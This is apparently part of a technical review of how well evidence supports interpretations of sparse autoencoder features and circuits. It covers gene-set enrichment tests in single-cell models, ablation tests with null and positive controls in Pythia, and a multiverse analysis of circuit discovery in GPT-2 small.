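Suppose the description of feature 28,098, "statistical coefficients and measurements in scientific contexts", scored 0.95. The score would be good evidence about what text activates the feature, at least for text like the test excerpts. But if nearly all the activation fell on one token, such as a percent sign, the score would be no evidence that Pythia-70M had learned anything, because random copies of the model also have such features. A feature that covered many different statistical terms with the same score would be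 much harder to find in a random copy.

The score would be weaker evidence about the dictionary. The SAEs trained on synthetic data reconstructed most of the activations, even though most of their directions weren't the true ones. Feature 28,098 could therefore have an accurate description and still mix several of the model's features or cover only part of one. Beating the frozen baselines would show that learning improved the dictionary as a whole, but not that this direction is right.

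The most useful evidence about the learned computation comes from outside the SAE. An ordinary SAE is trained only on the activations of one layer, with no information about how later layers use them. If a feature's effect on the model's predictions matches its description, patterns in the text that survive a random network therefore can't explain the match. If ablating feature 28,098 had the effect its description implies, that would be evidence of a learned role, which no auto-interpretability score can provide.

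## Gene-set enrichment of features in single-cell models

Biologists have sorted genes into sets with a shared function, such as DNA repair or cell division. Researchers who train SAEs on models of cells can therefore match a feature to these sets and don't need a language model to describe it. They usually do this with an enrichment test from genomics. The test's p-values are often tiny, and they depend heavily on which genes the researcher compares the feature with.

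Single-cell models learn from gene expression, the amount of RNA that a cell makes from each gene, measured separately in millions of cells. Geneformer, one such model, takes as input a list of the genes a cell expresses, ranked by expression. Each gene is a token, so an SAE feature is active on particular genes in particular cells. Researchers often summarize a feature by the 20 genes on which its average activation is highest.

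### Counting genes from a known set

Suppose that the background contains N genes, that K of them belong to some gene set, and that k of a feature's n top genes belong to it too. The null hypothesis is that the n genes are a random draw from the background. Fisher's exact test computes the probability of k or more hits:

p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i = k, …, min(n, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the fraction of all possible lists that contain exactly i genes from the set. These terms form the hypergeometric distribution, so some papers call the same calculation a hypergeometric test.

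Suppose a gene set contains 200 of a genome's 20,000 genes, and two of them are among a feature's top 20. A random list of 20 genes would contain 0.2 from the set on average, so the enrichment is tenfold, with p = 0.017. But genes that the cells don't express can't be in the top 20. If the cells express only 2,000 genes, including 150 from the set because cells of this type rely on that pathway, the set makes up 7.5% of the background. A random list would then contain 1.5 of its genes on average, so two hits are unremarkable.

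| Background | Share of background in the set | Hits | Enrichment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 genes | 1% | 2 of 20 | 10 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 expressed genes | 7.5% | 2 of 20 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 expressed genes | 7.5% | 20 of 200 | 1.33 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 expressed genes | 7.5% | 100 of 1,000 | 1.33 | 0.00001 |

The first two rows describe the same feature. The last three rows have the same enrichment, and the p-value falls only because the list gets longer.

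Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't correct for a wrong background. With four hits among the 20 genes, the p-value is about 0.00004 against the whole genome but 0.06 against the expressed genes. The first value is small enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 gene sets.

In *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, a blog post about another single-cell model, the length of a feature's gene list depends on how widely its activation is spread. The median list has about 25 genes, but the broadest features have thousands, so they can reach significance with much weaker enrichment. According to the post, a significant category can also be as generic as "cellular process".

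### An unreported background

Most published enrichment analyses in genomics have a problem with the background. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) examined 197 analyses that tested a list of genes for enrichment and found that only 8 described an appropriate background. They also repeated the test on seven RNA datasets, in which the experiments had detected about 38% of all genes. They compared the gene sets that were significant with the whole genome as background to those that were significant with only the detected genes. The overlap averaged only 44% (the number of sets on both lists divided by the number on at least one). They warn that the problem is worse for single-cell data, where an experiment may detect only a few thousand genes.

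A wrong background can hide real categories and create false ones. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* (2023) reports both errors for one list of 729 genes tested against four backgrounds.

*Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) describes two errors in enrichment software. Some tools discard every background gene without an annotation, which makes enrichments look weaker than they are. Others correct for multiple testing using only the gene sets that had at least one hit, which makes results look more significant than they are. This second error had a larger effect on lists of fewer than 500 genes. The effect would probably be larger still for a feature's top 20 genes, since most gene sets would have no hit.

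### Two atlases of features

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied the enrichment test to every layer of Geneformer and of scGPT, a similar model. Kendiukhov used Fisher's test to check the top 20 genes of each feature against five databases, which cover biological processes, pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation, and limited the false discovery rate to 5%.

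| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Cells | 2,000 from a leukaemia cell line, K562 | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features that were ever active | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with at least one significant annotation | 52.4% | 31.0% |

Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT has fewer annotated features because it receives expression levels as continuous values, while Geneformer receives ranks. But the cells also differ, which changes the genes that could enter a top 20, so the difference between the two percentages can't be attributed to the models alone.

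The total of 82,525 active features is a sum over 18 separate dictionaries, each of which Kendiukhov chose to give 4,608 features. Only 0.5% of the features were never active, so dictionaries twice as large might well have given a total nearly twice as high. Kendiukhov therefore misreads the total in taking it to mean that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions.

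If Kendiukhov corrected separately for each feature and database, a random gene list would get a false annotation from each database at most about 5% of the time, and from at least one of the five at most about 25% of the time. The observed rate of 52.4% is well above that, but these limits hold only if the enrichment test used the right background, and Kendiukhov doesn't say which background he used. The right one is the set of genes expressed in at least one of the 2,000 cells. It contains more than the 2,028 genes that each K562 cell expressed on average, because different cells express different genes. If the background were the whole genome, even a random draw from the expressed genes would look enriched for processes that are especially active in leukaemia cells.

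Kendiukhov could have detected this error by annotating random lists of 20 expressed genes in the same way, but the paper reports no such control. It does report annotations for 14.3% of the features that align with one of the 50 main axes of variation in a layer, and for 52.5% of those that don't. But only 189 features align with one of these axes, and their top genes might differ from those of other features in many ways.

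*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* (2026) reports significant annotations for about 64% of SAE features in AIDO.Cell, compared with about 34% of the model's raw activations. SAE features therefore seem to separate biological themes better than individual activation entries do. However, the 34% rate for raw activations suggests that a significant annotation is fairly easy to get.

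### Random maps with significant gene categories

Fisher's test has a second weakness, which using the right background doesn't fix. It treats the genes on a list as independent draws, but the expression levels of genes with a common function often rise and fall together, so when one of these genes is on a list, the others tend to be on it too.

Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, measured how badly this affects brain research. These studies start with a brain map, such as the density of one cell type in each region. Researchers correlate each gene's expression with the map, average the correlations within each gene category, and compare this average with that of randomly chosen genes. Fulcher and colleagues ran the procedure on 10,000 maps of random numbers and counted how often each category was significant after correction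 for multiple testing.

| Maps and expression data | Mouse, average category | Mouse, worst category | Human, average category | Human, worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random maps, each gene's expression shuffled separately | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| Random maps, real expression | 1.5% | 23% | 1.0% | 25% |
| Random maps with similar values in nearby regions, real expression | 2.8% | 37% | 2.2% | 36% |

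In the first row, shuffling has removed the correlations between genes. Real expression data raised the average false-positive rate 875-fold in mice and 582-fold in humans.

The size of the effect follows from the variance of an average. If each gene's correlation with a random map has variance 1 (after rescaling), and any two genes in a category of m genes correlate at r, then the category's average has variance

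(1 + (m − 1) r) / m

For independent genes, the variance of the average is 1/m. With 40 genes and a mean correlation of r = 0.1, the variance is 4.9 times as large, so the average typically falls 2.2 times as far from zero. A test that assumes independence would then give a significant result at the 0.05 threshold for about 38% of random maps. Genes in some categories are much more strongly correlated. In a category for short-term synaptic plasticity, the mean correlation was 0.38 in mice and 0.29 in humans.

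Brain-related categories have some of the strongest correlations, so the false positives look plausible. The category "learning" was significant for 20% of random maps of the mouse brain. In a literature survey, Fulcher and colleagues also found that studies were more likely to report categories with high false-positive rates.

One proposed test compares each category's score for the real map with its scores for random maps. Of 14 analyses of real brain data, 9 had significant categories when compared with random genes, 1 when compared with random maps, and none when the random maps also had similar values in nearby regions. For the density of oligodendrocytes, a type of brain cell, the p-values of "aerobic respiration" in these three comparisons were 0.0000005, 0.01 and 0.06.

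The first of these p-values may correctly show that genes for aerobic respiration follow oligodendrocyte density more closely than most random sets of genes do. But a category of tightly correlated genes will often be significant against random sets whatever the map shows, so this result is weak evidence of a link to oligodendrocytes in particular. Random genes are sometimes the stricter comparison. For the density of inhibitory neurons, 149 categories were significant against random maps and only 8 against random genes, because this map follows a pattern that many genes share.

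Fisher's test did better in Tarca, Bhatti and Romero (2013), *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*. They ran 16 methods on 42 datasets that compared patients with healthy people, and shuffled the sample labels 50 times per dataset so that any significant gene set was a false positive. At a threshold of 1%, four methods had false-positive rates of 4.9%, 15.8%, 17.2% and 37.9%. Over-representation analysis, which includes Fisher's test, had a rate of 2.5%. That is 2.5 times the threshold, but much lower than the rates of the worst methods. This rate is an average over gene sets, and Fulcher and colleagues found that the rate for some categories can be far above the average.

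Tarca and colleagues also checked where each method ranked the gene set for the disease under study. Over-representation analysis came second of the 16 methods, with a median rank in the top 18%. So an enrichment test can be a good guide to which pathways to study further, even if its p-values are too small.

For an SAE feature, the equivalent of a random brain map is a random direction in the activations. Genes that cells express together probably have similar activations in Geneformer, so the 20 genes furthest along almost any direction may share a function, much as the sentences furthest along random directions in BERT often shared a topic. The 52.4% annotation rate for SAE features would be strong evidence that the SAE had found biological structure if 5% of random directions in Geneformer got an annotation, but weak evidence if 45% did. Kendiukhov doesn't report the rate for random directions.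 Genes may also cluster for reasons unrelated to biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features in three such models, including Geneformer and scGPT, carry technical signals as well as biological ones.

### From shared pathways to regulation

An annotation is evidence that a feature's top genes share a pathway more often than chance would predict. For example, the top genes of feature 3,717 in Geneformer's first layer include CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, and the databases link the feature to cell division. Dividing cells express these genes together, so a model could learn to group them without learning which gene controls which.

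One of the five databases lists the known targets of transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Geneformer's features had 2,222 significant enrichments for these target lists. These enrichments don't necessarily show that the features represent a factor's control of its targets, because the targets may share a feature simply because cells tend to express them at the same time.

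Kendiukhov went beyond annotation with two kinds of intervention. The first was to ablate 50 richly annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and measure how the model's output scores changed for genes in the annotated set and for all other genes:

specificity = |average change for genes in the set| / |average change for other genes|

The median was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov concludes that ablating a feature specifically disrupts its annotated biology.

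This measure can be high even when ablation doesn't affect the gene set specifically, because it averages the changes before taking the absolute value. Increases and decreases cancel, and they cancel more completely over the many other genes than over the few in the set. Suppose ablation shifted each gene's score up or down at random, independently of the others, with 50 genes in the set and 2,000 outside it. The median specificity would then be √(2,000/50), or about 6.3. Real changes are unlikely to be independent between genes, so this isn't an estimate for Geneformer, but it shows that 2.36 isn't evidence of specificity without a comparison with random gene sets of the same size.

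Testing an annotation by ablation is also partly circular. A feature gets its annotation because its top genes belong to the set, and it is most active on those genes, so ablating it should affect them most. A fair control set would contain as many of the feature's top genes as the annotated set does, with the rest chosen at random. If the annotated set still changed more, the annotation would have predicted an effect that the top genes alone don't explain.

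For nine of the ten most specific features, ablation lowered the scores of the annotated genes, as it should if the feature helps to predict them. In scGPT, however, the median specificity was 0.98, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to setting every gene's expression to 1 in that experiment because the original values were no longer available.

For the second intervention, Kendiukhov used data from experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in real K562 cells, and ran 20 cells for each of 100 genes through Geneformer. For 92 of these genes, at least one feature at layer 11 changed significantly. Of the 100 genes, 48 code for transcription factors with known targets. If Geneformer has learned regulation, reducing a factor's activity should change features whose top genes are that factor's targets.

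This happened for only 3 of the 48 factors. Kendiukhov then trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung, in case the leukaemia cells had been too uniform. The result at the same layer was 5 of 48, none of them among the original three. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, 48 tests would give 2.4 false positives on average, so both results are close to what chance would produce.

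The criterion for success was 30%, so this was the kind of test Meehl recommended, one that the explanation could fail. The result is good evidence against reading the annotations as knowledge of regulation. Kendiukhov goes further and concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the SAEs, which is harder to establish. An average of only 2.5 features responded to each gene, 20 cells is a small sample, and the database contains only a fraction of the true targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. One could check whether the known targets stand out in the expression data from the same 20 cells, without using Geneformer. If they don't, no analysis of Geneformer's features could have been expected to find them.

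### Labels that must beat an untrained dictionary

*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) uses a stricter rule for labelling features. Lu and colleagues trained a chat model, RumiFold, to predict protein structures and answer questions about protein functions. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the activations the model reads when it answers, and compared the features with annotations of 100,000 proteins in the Swiss-Prot database. The candidate labels were 562 concepts that apply to single amino acids, such as binding a metal, and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins, such as belonging to a family.

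A feature was labeled with a concept only if it predicted that concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of equal size did. This differs from Fisher's test in two ways. First, held-out predictions measure how well a feature matches a concept, so a weak match doesn't become a strong one when the data grow. Second, the untrained dictionary is tested on the same proteins and the same long list of concepts, so the comparison accounts for matches that arise by chance or because related proteins have similar activations.

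| SAE | Features with a label | Active-site concepts with their own feature, of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on RumiFold, after training on protein functions | 13.7% | 19 |
| Trained on RumiFold, before training on protein functions | 13.6% | 13 |
| Trained on the input from ESM-C | 21.3% | 7 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | not reported |

The gap between 13.7% and 1.1% is strong evidence that training the dictionary matters. The 13.7% is not comparable to the 52.4% for Geneformer, because the models, concepts and tests all differ.

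In the third row, the activations of ESM-C, a separate protein model that supplies RumiFold's input, gave more labelled features than RumiFold's own. This limits what the labels show about RumiFold, because most labelled features detect a protein family or domain, and RumiFold could have inherited much of that information from ESM-C. The last column, which counts concepts for active sites (the parts of an enzyme that carry out its reaction), is better evidence that RumiFold adds something. Lu and colleagues present the labels as descriptions, not causal tests, because they did not ablate any features. They also count a missing Swiss-Prot annotation as a negative, so some features may lack a label they deserve.

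The untrained dictionary has to be the same size because a larger one has more chances to match. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, which compares models that analyse images of tissue. For each of 52 cell types, they looked for the SAE feature that best followed the cell type's marker genes across the tissue. The SAEs had between 6,144 and 20,480 features, depending on the model. If an unrelated feature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing as a match for a given cell type, the smallest dictionary would contain a false match 46% of the time and the largest 87% of the time.

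To make the comparison fair, Vilars and colleagues sorted every model's features into 3,000 groups and scored the groups. The share of features with a label, as in the Geneformer atlas, is less sensitive to dictionary size, but it rises with the number of gene sets that each feature can match. In the comparison by Vilars and colleagues, three models trained on ordinary images provide a baseline of 0.214 to 0.232. Models trained on tissue images scored 0.299 to 0.371, so much of the match with cell types doesn't depend on training on tissue images.

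## Features enriched for a token, tested by ablation

Kendiukhov ablated 50 enriched features of Geneformer but had no comparable features as controls. Wu (2026), in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ran a similar experiment on language models and included control features. Ablation supported the role implied by the enrichment for 45% of the enriched features and almost none of the control features.

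Wu judges a test by three rates. The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately meaningless candidates that pass the test, and the positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that pass. The consequence agreement rate is the share of passing candidates for which an independent experiment confirms what the test was meant to show. A perfect score alone can be meaningless, as in one of Wu's physics examples, where a model that sets every state to zero predicts its own future perfectly because zero always follows zero.

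### From 1,200 sequences to 600 labelled features

Wu trained four SAEs, on layers 4 and 8 of Pythia-160M and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-410M. Each has 6,144 or 8,192 features, with 32 active at a time. Wu divided 1,200 sequences of Wikipedia text into consecutive blocks of 720 for training the SAEs, 240 for labelling the features and 240 for the ablations. The blocks contain different articles, so a feature can't pass the ablation test just because it responds to an article from the labelling block.

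A feature's label is the next token that is most enriched when the feature is active:

enrichment = P(next token is t | feature active) / P(next token is t)

If "York" comes next at 0.1% of all positions but at 5% of the positions where a feature is active, the feature's enrichment for "York" is 50. For any token t, enrichment also equals P(feature active | next token is t) / P(feature active), so it can't exceed 1 / P(feature active). A feature reaches this limit if it is active every time t comes next, even if t occurs only a few times. The top features in Wu's first ranking were for tokens with only 3 to 29 occurrences, so Wu later required at least 60 occurrences.

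The threshold for passing was an enrichment of four, which is low for a rarely active feature. In an invented example, a token comes next at 60 of 30,000 positions, and a feature is active at 100 of the 30,000. If the token comes next at just one of those 100 positions by chance, the enrichment is (1/100) / (60/30,000) = 5. Between 605 and 1,453 features passed in each setting, a third to a half of those Wu scored. But Wu ablated only the 150 most enriched features per setting, 600 in all, and their median enrichment was above 50.

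### Sixteen meaningless features

In each setting, Wu also scored four nulls:

- a random direction in the activations
- the direction of the most enriched feature, with its entries shuffled
- the same direction with random noise added
- the feature that was active least often

None of the 16 nulls scored above 1.2, so the null acceptance rate was zero. Wu concedes that these nulls test little, probably because of how enrichment is calculated. The first three aren't SAE features, so Wu measured their activity by projecting the activations onto the direction and setting negative values to zero. If the projection is positive at half of all positions, the enrichment can't exceed two, whatever the direction represents. The noisy copies had a cosine similarity of about 0.86 with the original directions, but their enrichment was only 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the originals. In an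 earlier run with a different kind of label, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed.

Features from a copy of Pythia with random weights would be a harder test. Heap and colleagues found that such features often respond to a single token. Many tokens have a typical successor, so some of these features would probably pass.

### What ablation supported

To test a feature with label C, Wu subtracted its contribution from the activations and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose at positions where C comes next (ΔL_C) and at all others (ΔL_other):

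S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error of the difference

Ablation supports the feature if S exceeds 1.96 and ΔL_C is positive. Wu first used a ratio of the two losses, much like Kendiukhov's specificity, but dropped it after a near-zero denominator gave one feature a score of 1,644.

For 191 of the 600 features, the label was too rare in the last block to test. Of these, 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend". It occurs 140 times in the labelling block, all in one article, so about a fifth of the selected features got their label from a single article. Another four features had no suitable control, which left 405 to test.

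Each of the 405 enriched features had three matched controls: features from the same SAE with a similar frequency and strength of activation but a different label. Wu ablated each control and measured the effect on the original feature's label. Ablation supported 45% of the enriched features (24% to 58% across the four settings) and 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points. The interval is about three times as wide as it would be for 405 independent features, mainly because many features share a label and the settings differ.

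The 0.5% figure slightly exaggerates the contrast. Wu counted a set of controls as supported only if at least two of its three controls passed, while each enriched feature had to pass just once. If only the first control in each set is counted, the rate is 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance at this threshold.

The gap between 45% and 2% is good evidence that enrichment carries information about function. Enrichment doesn't establish the function of any given feature, though, since more than half of the features failed the ablation test. Choosing only the most enriched features helps little, as ablation supported 55% of the top 10 per setting and 52% of the top 50.

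Wu had chosen the main comparison in advance and promised to withdraw the claim if the interval included zero. The first run gave 46% against 7%. After seeing this result, Wu changed the labels, the ablation method, the standard error and the controls. The gap hardly changed, so these choices probably didn't create it, but the final figures are less protected from bias than if Wu had planned the whole analysis in advance.

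### Sample size and position

S is a z-score, so it grows with the square root of the number of sequences. With unlimited text, even a feature with a trivial effect on its label would pass if the effect had the right sign. The 45% pass rate therefore depends partly on how much text Wu used. More text would also raise the pass rate of the controls, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either alone.

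The ASA statement also warns that large effects can produce unimpressive p-values in small samples. This could happen with the rarest label Wu tested, which is the next token at only 31 positions.

The controls are matched for how active they are, but not for where they are active. A feature enriched for C is active unusually often just before C, so ablating it changes the activations there more than elsewhere. Ablating a control that is mostly active before other tokens can do little to the prediction of C. So some of the gap may reflect where the features are active rather than what their directions do. A stricter control would subtract a random vector of the same size at the same positions. This weakens the case for the features that passed, but it makes the failures more striking, because those features had the same advantage over their controls.

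Passing the test also doesn't show that the label is broad enough. A feature that helps to predict every month could be labeled "June" and still pass, because the test compares "June" with the average of all other positions. Comparing the loss on "June" with the loss on "July" would reveal the mistake.

### Testing the ablation test

When a feature fails, either it lacks the proposed role or the test missed its effect. To find out how often the test misses real effects, Wu used positive controls, directions that ought to pass. For each label, Wu computed the gradient of the label's logit, the score from which the model calculates a token's probability, and ablated that direction. A small change to the activations affects the logit most when it is made along the gradient.

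| Setting | Directions ablated | Detected by the test | Harmed the label less than other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 94 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 110 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 55% | 19% |

In the larger model, the positive controls often had the opposite of the intended effect, possibly because a gradient describes a small change, while ablation removes the whole component along that direction. If the component is negative, removing it raises the label's score. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a related problem in a small SAE with known features, where an intervention with the wrong sign had a measured effect of exactly zero because the output function cut off negative values.

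Wu accepted the positive controls only in the two Pythia-160M settings. In those settings, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. If the test misses 10% of real effects and never supports a false one, the true share of enriched features with an effect is 40% / 0.9, or about 44%, so missed effects would explain few of the failures. But the test may detect a smaller share of real effects in ordinary features, because Wu chose the gradient directions used as positive controls for their strong influence on the label. Wu also used S both to decide which settings were valid and to measure detection in them.

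Judging from the figures, ablation supported about half of the enriched features in the Pythia-410M settings. Without working positive controls, nobody can tell how many of the other half have an effect that the test failed to detect.

### Adding a feature where it is silent

Wu also tried the reverse intervention, activating a feature where it is normally inactive to check whether this helped the model predict the label.

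| | Activation supports | Activation doesn't support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation supports | 162 | 21 | 183 |
| Ablation doesn't support | 100 | 122 | 222 |
| Total | 262 | 143 | 405 |

Activation supported 65% of the features, and at least one of the two interventions supported 70%. Wu did not run matched controls for activation, so the 65% has no baseline and isn't directly comparable to the 45%.

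For the 100 features supported only by activation, other features may compensate when one is ablated. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas of AI assistants, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it, and uses steering for this reason. Ablating several features together can reveal more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating equally active control sets left it at 93.6% on average. However, activating a feature shows what it can make the model do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary text.

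### Other labels and other dictionaries

How often interventions agree with a feature's label depends on how the researcher chose the label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, whose direction promotes the same tokens that activate them, from output features, which, when amplified, raise the probability of the tokens they promote. In two Gemma 2 models, few features scored highly on both measures. Strongly amplifying one feature that is active on "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary", rather than write about anything primary. A label based on the token at the active position would have missed this effect, but Wu's next-token label might well have been "school".

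*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) labels each feature from its direction alone, using the token that the direction promotes most. Ablating these features changed that token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for control features active on the same prompts. These effects are much larger than chance could explain, but the comparison favours the labelled features, because each label already describes the feature's direct effect on the output and each test used the prompt that activates the feature most.

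Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features whose directions align with a single token in several larger models. In 178 of 208 layer tests, the token's logit fell significantly more than with controls of similar activation strength, after correction for multiple tests. Most individual effects were small. For features aligned with ordinary nouns, about half of the total, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the token's odds by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1 when ablated.

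The results also depend on the choice of SAE. On Gemma 3 1B, the token's rank after ablation stayed within about twice its original value for 91% of features from one family of SAEs and 68% from another. Wu's 45% comes from small SAEs trained on only 720 sequences, so it could easily differ for the large public SAEs that most researchers use.

Gradients are better than association for finding features with large effects. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features per task and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task.

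Ablations of larger components need matched controls too. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, selected the five attention heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for copying a word from earlier in the prompt. On held-out prompts, ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random control sets had as large an effect. The evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was much weaker (p = 0.078), and it weakened further in a larger run (p = 0.274).

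Huang's controls would have been of little use with the ablation code Huang started from, which removed the wrong thing. It set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed its heads together. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of the corrected ablation (r = 0.06), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

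## One circuit analysis run under 15,840 sets of choices

Huang's faulty ablation code picked out the wrong attention heads, but researchers can also get different circuits from code that works as intended. To find a circuit, they have to make decisions such as how to ablate a component and how to judge the result, and most of these decisions have several reasonable options. Psychologists and statisticians had already studied the same problem in ordinary data analysis.

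### One test, several possible tests

An ordinary p-value assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose a researcher plots the results for two kinds of prompt, sees a larger difference for the first kind and tests only that one, at the 0.05 threshold. With other data they would have tested the second kind, so they get a false positive whenever either difference is significant by chance, which happens 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8% of the time.

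In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that many false findings arise this way. They distinguish it from fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best one, and they don't think most researchers fish. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on maths problems about health care and Republicans on problems about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are perhaps more sensitive to context. Either analysis would seem obvious to someone who had seen only that dataset. Stating the hypothesis in advance doesn't prevent this, because many different tests fit the same hypothesis.

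*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with 20 people per group and no real effect, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses reached p < 0.05.

| What the researcher can choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Either of two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
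| Whether to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

With a threshold of 0.01, all four choices together still gave a false-positive rate of 21.5%. These rates assume a researcher who finds a significant analysis whenever one exists, so they are upper limits for someone who lets the data guide a single choice among the same options. Simmons and his coauthors also ran a real experiment in which 20 students heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth than the others (p = 0.040).

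One remedy is to preregister the whole analysis. Another is a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs every defensible combination of choices and reports how much the results vary. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman value this mainly as a way to criticise a study and are more doubtful about using it to find the right answer. Some combinations may answer different questions, and then there is no reason to expect their results to agree. The most frequent result is also not necessarily the most likely to be correct, because its frequency depends on which options the researcher included. The paper describes two teams that ran multiverse analyses on the same datasets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any link was small, and the other found a substantial link for girls' use of social media.

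### Seven choices and nine statements

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a preregistered multiverse analysis of circuits in GPT-2 small. The task was again indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names. Mahale took each option from a published implementation. A specification is one complete set of options. For pairs of specifications with the same option in a given row, the last column of the table gives the share that still led to different statements about the model.

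| Choice | Options | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the activations outside the circuit | 7 | 70.1% |
| Quantity that the discovery method tries to explain | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that the circuit must reach | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to make the corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompt | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which picks the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

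Two of the seven replacement methods don't use corrupted prompts, so the second and fifth rows combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. That makes 4 × 22 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. Mahale left out a seventh quantity to explain because an error in the software library caused a crash.

The discovery methods use gradients to estimate the importance of each of the 32,491 connections, or edges, between GPT-2 small's components. The threshold then determined the circuit's size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. In 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 circuits.

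A program turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The statement gave the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed) and the part of the model where it was concentrated (early, middle or late layers). Of all pairs of specifications, 73.2% produced different statements (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). Only nine statements occurred, so the highest possible rate was 8/9, or 88.9%.

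The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. Mahale's loosest criterion for filing a statement was that 80% of the specifications produce it. Even a simpler set of two statements, meant for people affected by a system's decisions, didn't meet this criterion, because the more common one came from 72.9% of the specifications.

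No single choice explains the disagreement. Agreeing on a metric reduces it most, perhaps because the metrics measure different things. Comprehensiveness measures how much performance suffers without the circuit, while sufficiency measures how well the circuit performs alone. The row for the seed shows only that fixing the seed would hardly reduce the disagreement while everything else varies. Changing the seed alone could still change the circuit.

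The metrics also contributed unequal numbers of circuits. Comprehensiveness rejected 13 of its 3,960 specifications and sufficiency rejected 3,083, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the circuits instead of the planned quarter. The 41.1% figure therefore can't be the probability that the behaviour lies in the early layers. A different mix of metrics might have put another statement first.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

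The two most common statements could both be true, although Mahale writes that they contradict each other. Judging from the published counts, they describe circuits of very different sizes. About 87% of the "early layers, distributed" statements come from circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which is 15% or 31% of the whole model. The "sparse" statements come mostly from circuits of 10 or 20 edges. The model's few most important edges could lie in late layers while most of the next 10,000 lie in early ones.

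Size also explains much of the low overlap between circuits. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median pair had an index of 0.04. But if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their index is only 0.001. The distribution of circuit sizes implies that about 47% of all pairs could not have exceeded 0.04 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller.

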